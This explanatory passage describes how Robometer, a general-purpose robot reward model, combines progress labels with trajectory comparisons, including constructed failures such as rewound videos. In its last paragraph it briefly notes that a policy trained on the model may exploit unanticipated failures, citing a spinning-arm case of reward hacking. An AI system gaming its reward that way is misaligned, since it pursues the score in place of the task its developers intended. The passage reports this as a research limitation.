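Developers train a general-purpose reward model on data from many tasks and robots so that others can use it without collecting comparisons for each new task. *Robometer* (2026) explains that earlier models of this kind learned only from progress labels, which state how far along a task is in each frame of a video. Such labels work well within one successful demonstration, but they don't show how a clumsy attempt ranks against a good one or how to score a failure.

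Robometer therefore trains on two losses together. A progress loss compares the model's predictions with progress labels on each frame of expert demonstrations, and a second loss measures how well the model predicts which of two trajectories is better. The progress loss also acts as a regulariser, because tying particular frames to particular values fixes the constant that equal-length comparisons leave undetermined.

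Some pairs include real failures, and the developers construct others automatically by rewinding a video, so that a robot seems to undo its work, or by comparing videos across different tasks. The pairs give the model many examples of bad behaviour that expert demonstrations lack. In the developers' tests, the comparison loss improved Robometer's ability to distinguish successful from suboptimal trajectories even when all the original videos came from experts.

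These constructed failures cover a wider range of behaviour than a few hundred comparisons of one robot, but they include only failures the developers thought of. A policy trained on the finished model may still learn others, as Tien and colleagues' spinning arm did. The regularisers in REBEL and VARP need a current policy, and a general reward model has none when its developers train it. They could apply only later, if someone fine-tunes the model with comparisons from a particular robot.
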